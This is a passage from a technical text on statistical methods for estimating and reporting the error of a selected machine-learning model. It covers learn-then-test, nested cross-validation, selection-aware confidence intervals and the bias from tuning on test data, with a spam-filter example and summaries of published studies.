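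The average improvement for sparse regression also depends on a few datasets. In the later version, the penalty lowered the test error on four of the 13 datasets, raised it on five and left it the same to three decimals on the other four. The two largest gains come from datasets with 44 and 120 examples, and without them the average improvement is about 1%. The penalty helped more consistently with decision trees, lowering the test error on nine datasets and raising it on four.

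For sparse regression, the method takes about 18 times as much computation as ordinary cross-validation, so Cory-Wright and Gómez compared it with a simpler use of the same computing time, averaging each score over 20 different five-fold partitions. Repetition lowered the test error of sparse regression by 3.1%, while the penalty lowered it by 5.6%. Repetition also raised the test error of decision trees by 2.7%, so it isn't guaranteed to help either, although it did help in the larger experiments of Nagler and colleagues.

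Rules that favour simple models did worse than picking the lowest score. The one-standard-error rule raised the test error by 4.6% for sparse regression and 9.7% for decision trees. Choosing the simplest model in Lei's confidence set raised it by about 21% for both. Picking the setting whose predictions vary least between folds reduced the measured instability by 27.5% for sparse regression but raised the test error by 24.7%. A very stable model may have learned too little from the data.

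## Reporting the risk of the selected model

After a search, the chosen filter's validation error is probably too low, so the developer has to replace or correct it before anyone quotes it as the filter's error rate. Of the available methods, testing the filter on data that played no part in the search gives the strongest guarantee.

### A fresh test set, used once

Suppose the developer chooses a filter, then collects 1,000 new emails and scores the filter on them once. The filter does not depend on those emails, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to it as it does to a single candidate fixed in advance. For a loss between 0 and 1, the risk is within 0.043 of the test score with probability 0.95. This bound is the same whether the search tried 20 settings or 20 million, and whether or not the training was stable.

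For an error rate, the kl inequality gives a tighter bound than Hoeffding's inequality. If the filter mislabels 80 of the 1,000 emails, the kl inequality bounds its risk by 0.103 with probability 0.95, while the one-sided Hoeffding bound is 0.119.

It is difficult to use the test set only once. If a developer sees a poor result, changes the filter and scores it on the same emails, those emails become validation data, and the bounds for adaptive searches apply from then on. Retraining on the test emails after the evaluation produces a new filter that has not been tested.

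A test set also uses up data. If the developer with 500 emails keeps 100 for testing, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of only ±0.136, and there are 100 fewer emails for training and tuning. Baygin and colleagues still consider a single split into training, validation and test data a reasonable compromise for expensive deep networks, as long as related examples stay on the same side of the split.

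### Learn-then-test

Without a fresh test set, the developer can still get a guarantee for the deployed filter by deciding in advance how much risk is acceptable. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat each setting as a hypothesis test. The hypothesis is that the setting's risk exceeds a limit α, and the developer keeps only the settings for which the validation data are strong evidence against it:

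1. Fix a list of T settings, the limit α and a failure probability δ, and train the models without the validation data.
2. Compute a p-value for each setting, which limits the chance that a model with a risk above α would score this low.
3. Certify every setting whose p-value is at most δ/T.
4. Deploy any certified setting, or none if no setting passes.

A setting whose risk is above α passes with probability at most δ/T. By the union bound, the chance that any such setting passes is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every certified setting has a risk of at most α, and the developer may choose among them in any way. The developer can even reuse the validation data, for example to find the certified filter that loses the least legitimate mail. The validation estimate of how much legitimate mail that filter loses is then optimistic, because the same data were used to choose it.

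When the validation score V(t) is below α, Hoeffding's inequality gives the p-value

exp(−2m(α − V(t))²)

and otherwise the p-value is 1. With these p-values, step 3 certifies exactly those settings for which V(t) + sqrt(ln(T/δ)/(2m)) is at most α. This is the one-sided union bound from the section on fixed lists, so the method improves on that bound only through better p-values or a better way of sharing out δ.

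Both improvements matter for the spam filter. With α = 0.05, δ = 0.1, 20 settings and 1,000 validation emails, a setting needs a p-value of at most 0.005. Under Hoeffding's inequality, even a filter that made no errors would have a p-value of 0.0067 and fail. For 0-or-1 losses, the developer can instead use the exact binomial probability that a filter with a risk of 0.05 makes no more errors than were observed, a refinement listed in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection*. Any filter with at most 32 errors then passes.

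Fixed sequence testing avoids dividing δ by T. The developer orders the settings from most to least promising without looking at the validation data, then tests each one at the full level δ until one fails. To certify any bad setting, the developer must certify the first bad one in the order, which happens with probability at most δ. In the example, a filter can now make up to 40 errors and still pass. A filter with a true risk of 0.035 would pass about 83% of the time if it came first, compared with 34% when δ is divided by 20. But one early failure ends the procedure, so a poor order can keep the developer from reaching the good settings. Angelopoulos and colleagues reduce this danger by starting the sequence at several points and dividing δ among the starts.

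The 2026 monograph gives an example with 12 image classifiers, 10,000 validation images and α = δ = 0.2. Eight classifiers scored 0.201 or worse and failed. The other four scored between 0.161 and 0.163, with p-values below 10^(−12), and passed. Picking the lowest score would have selected the same classifier as learn-then-test. The monograph also reports that, over 100 random splits, picking the lowest score exceeded the limit 53% of the time and learn-then-test 3% of the time. Those rates do not fit the example, where the best classifiers are far below the limit, so they are weak evidence for how much learn-then-test helps.

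For validation data that arrive in batches, the monograph replaces the p-value with an e-value, a non-negative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 if the setting's risk is above α. A setting passes when its e-value reaches T/δ. The developer can update a suitably built e-value after every batch and stop at any time without weakening the guarantee.

Learn-then-test certifies that the risk is below a limit but does not estimate the risk. It works best for settings that can be changed without retraining, such as the spam probability above which the filter blocks a message, because all T candidates can then use the same trained model.

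### Nested cross-validation

A developer with only 500 emails may be unable to spare a validation set, let alone a test set. Nested cross-validation, which the opening section introduced as Stone's "double cross", uses every email for training, tuning and scoring. For the 20 values of λ, the steps are:

1. Split the 500 emails into five outer folds and set one aside.
2. Run ordinary five-fold cross-validation on the other 400 emails for all 20 values, and pick the λ with the lowest score. The folds in this step are the inner folds.
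3. Train a filter with that λ on all 400 emails and score it on the outer fold.
4. Repeat for the other four outer folds and average the five scores.

To get the filter to deploy, the developer runs step 2 on all 500 emails, then trains on all of them with the chosen λ. Nesting therefore changes the reported error but not the deployed filter.

Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, measured the bias from reporting the winning score instead of the nested estimate. They simulated datasets of 40 samples, 20 from each of two classes, with 6,000 features unrelated to the class, so every classifier had a true error of 50%. When they tuned a classifier by ten-fold cross-validation, its winning score averaged 37.8% error and was below 30% on 18.5% of the datasets.

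The nested estimate averaged 54.2%. The excess over 50% seems to arise because the outer loop left out one sample at a time. Removing one sample from two equal classes tilts the classifier towards the wrong answer for that sample, a mild form of what happened to the majority learner under leave-one-out. Varma and Simon attribute the excess to training on 39 samples instead of 40, but this cannot be the cause, because the error is 50% at any training size when there is nothing to learn.

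### What the nested estimate describes

Each outer score is an unbiased estimate of its own filter's risk. But the five outer filters may each have a different λ, and none of them is the deployed filter. The average of the five scores estimates the risk of the whole procedure, including tuning, when run on 400 emails. *Reliable estimation of prediction errors for QSAR models under model uncertainty*, a simulation study of models that predict chemical properties from molecular structure, also found that outer-loop errors were unbiased for the training size actually used, while inner-loop errors were too optimistic to trust.

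Nested cross-validation is ordinary cross-validation of a training algorithm that includes tuning, so it has the same weaknesses. In particular, the error bars of Bayle and colleagues are valid only if tuning and training together are stable enough. If the outer folds choose very different values of λ, the developer should report that. The candidates may only be nearly tied, but the procedure may also be unstable.

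With K outer folds, K′ inner folds and T candidates, the estimate takes K × (K′T + 1) training runs. For the spam filter that is 505, on top of the 101 needed to choose and train the deployed filter. Baygin and colleagues count the runs for five hyperparameters with four values each, which make 1,024 combinations. With ten outer and five inner folds, the full grid takes 51,210. Using three inner folds reduces this to 30,730, and keeping five but trying only 100 random combinations in each outer fold reduces it to 5,010. A developer who used the outer scores to shorten the list of candidates would save more runs, but the estimate would be biased again.

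Bates and colleagues use the name "nested cross-validation" for a different method, which estimates how uncertain a cross-validation score is for one fixed setting. *Fast Computation of Nested Cross-Validation for Penalized Regression* (2026) reports that this method takes 3,000 training runs with five folds and the suggested 200 repetitions. Applying it to each of 20 values of λ would take 60,000 runs. For penalised regression, the paper replaces the repeated training with a single fit and some matrix algebra.

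### When nesting is worth its cost

Wainer and Cawley (2018), in *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications*, argue that nesting is usually unnecessary for choosing a learning algorithm. They compared 12 algorithms on 115 two-class datasets. On half of each dataset, they chose the best algorithm once by nested cross-validation and once by the ordinary cross-validation score from tuning, then measured both choices' accuracy on the other half. The two methods picked the same algorithm 62% of the time, and 71% of the time when choosing among the three best algorithms. When they disagreed, the difference in accuracy was usually small.

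They used a lenient standard for "small", counting a difference as irrelevant if it was smaller than the error of the nested estimate, which is large on small datasets. Their result also depends on all the algorithms having few hyperparameters (one to three), because selection optimism is then similar for every algorithm and mostly cancels in the comparison. Even so, gradient boosting, which had the most hyperparameters, ranked first by the ordinary score and third by the nested one. The effect was stronger for the kernel method that Cawley and Talbot tested, mentioned in the last section. With a separate hyperparameter for every input, it looked better than its simpler version by the ordinary score, but by the nested score it was significantly worse on 7 of 13 datasets and better on only one.

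Wainer and Cawley ask which algorithm to use, and they accept that the ordinary cross-validation score is biased as a measure of accuracy. Someone who has to publish an error rate needs an estimate without that bias. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset* (2026), for example, compares many prediction pipelines on limited data, and uses five outer and five inner folds to report the winner's performance without bias. Baygin and colleagues recommend nested cross-validation when the search is extensive, the dataset is small or has many inputs, or the claim is important. It adds little when the developer has fixed everything in advance and has a large test set.

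### Intervals that allow for selection

Another approach is to keep the winning score and correct its error bar, as the union bound does. With 20 candidates and 1,000 validation emails, the union bound widens the interval from ±0.043 to ±0.058.

The selected model's score needs more correction when the candidates are close in quality. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, simulated candidates with normally distributed scores and computed an ordinary 90% confidence interval for the selected one. When one candidate was clearly the best, the interval contained its true value 88.8% of the time, because the same candidate was selected almost every time. When all the candidates were equally good, the interval contained the true value less than 1% of the time.

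Neufeld and colleagues also point out a weakness of the union bound. In a simulation with one truly better candidate, the 90% union-bound intervals contained the winner's true value 98.3% of the time overall, but only 81.1% of the time when a worse candidate won by luck. They therefore prefer conditional intervals, which contain the true value at the stated rate whichever candidate wins. A developer who wants 90% of published intervals to be correct over many projects can rely on the union bound. The case for conditional intervals is strongest when someone will act on this particular winner, because the union bound is least reliable when a worse candidate has won.

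Conditional intervals have a price. One standard method can produce extremely wide intervals when there are close competitors. Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, shorten them by adding randomness to the selection, much like the noisy selection in the section on adaptive searches. A candidate wins with a probability proportional to

exp(score / (τ × spread of the scores))

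where a higher score is better. The developer sets τ to limit the expected loss in the winner's score. With 20 candidates, τ = 0.033 limits it to a tenth of the scores' standard deviation. In a simulated example, the standard method's intervals were about six times as long. Splitting the data in half gave intervals of similar length to the new ones but led to worse choices.

A third method uses the bootstrap, which resamples the original dataset many times with replacement and repeats the analysis on each resample. Karim (2026), in *Does a Developed Comorbidity Index Really Add Value?*, tested it on a common problem in medicine, where a research team builds several indices that predict survival from a patient's other illnesses, picks the best and reports how much it improves on a standard index. The team scores the indices on the same patients it used to fit them, so the bootstrap has to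 correct for the bias from both training and selection.

Usual practice is to select a model once and then estimate its optimism on the resampled data. The selection-aware version repeats the selection in every resample. The table shows how often the 95% intervals contained the true improvement in simulations with 150 patients and equally good candidate models.

| Candidates | Winner chosen once | Winner chosen again in every resample |
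|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 94% |
| 5 | 89% | 94% |
| 20 | 78% | 92% |
| 100 | 70% | 91% |

The selection-aware interval has coverage slightly below 95%, but it needs no extra computation. When the new index was no better, the usual practice with 100 candidates produced a false claim of improvement in about 30% of simulated studies, against an intended 2.5%.

Adding patients does not solve the problem. With 20 candidates, the usual interval contained the truth 78% of the time at 100 patients and 79% at 300. The bias shrinks with more data, but the interval shrinks just as fast. For the 20 coin-tossing classifiers, the best score is on average about 1.87 standard errors too low, whether there are 100 validation emails or 10,000. The problem is smaller when candidates differ in quality, but in Karim's simulations with 100 such candidates, the usual interval still contained the truth only about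 80% of the time. Karim leaves open a full proof that the selection-aware version works when candidates are exactly tied.

### Tuning on the test set

Some researchers tune on the test set and report the winning score without correction. Fregonara and colleagues point out that this is common on benchmarks that withhold their official test labels, because researchers then use one public split for both tuning and reporting. They measured how much this inflates results in their experiment with 36,000 models, introduced in the section on adaptive searches.

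For each of five tasks, the table averages results over eight architectures, with 30 runs of each architecture. The gain is the test accuracy of the setting chosen by test score minus that of the setting chosen by validation score. Run-to-run variation is the standard deviation of the validation-tuned model's test accuracy. The last two columns give the number of architectures that overtook a rival.

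| Task | Gain from tuning on test data (points) | Run-to-run variation (points) | Only one architecture tuned on test data | All tuned on test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D (simplified digits) | 1.1 | 2.2 | 3 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 0.12 | 0.25 | 1 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| RTE (textual entailment) | 1.8 | 2.3 | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 1.3 | 1.3 | 5 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
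| CoLA (grammar) | 0.6 | 0.9 | 4 of 8 | 1 of 8 |

The gain from tuning on test data was smaller than the run-to-run variation in 35 of the 40 combinations of architecture and task. When Fregonara and colleagues tuned every architecture on the test data, the rankings changed only by two swaps between neighbours that were too close to separate with either test or validation tuning. When they tuned just one architecture on the test data and its rivals on validation data, that architecture moved ahead of a rival it had trailed in 18 of the 40 combinations.

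A test-tuned result can therefore be compared fairly only with other test-tuned results. Comparing the gain from test tuning with run-to-run variation also understates the harm, because averaging over runs reduces the variation but not the gain, which always favours the test-tuned model. On RTE, averaging 30 runs reduces the variation to about 0.4 points and leaves the gain at 1.8 points.

The experiment relied on random search and had a small budget of 30 settings per run, although Fregonara and colleagues extended the search for one model to 100 settings and still found an advantage. They suggest that regression might show larger gains than the five tasks they tested, which were all classification of images or text.

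### What a report should state

Baygin and colleagues consider it insufficient to say only that a result comes from ten-fold cross-validation. A reader can judge an error rate if the report states:

- whether the figure describes the deployed model or the procedure that produced it, and whether the developer retrained after scoring
- where the scored examples came from, and how many independent units (senders or patients, for example) they include
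- how many settings the developer scored, including discarded ones and saved checkpoints, and whether earlier scores guided the search
- which steps used the scored examples before the final evaluation, including feature selection, rescaling and filling in missing values
- the interval, its confidence level and whether it allows for selection
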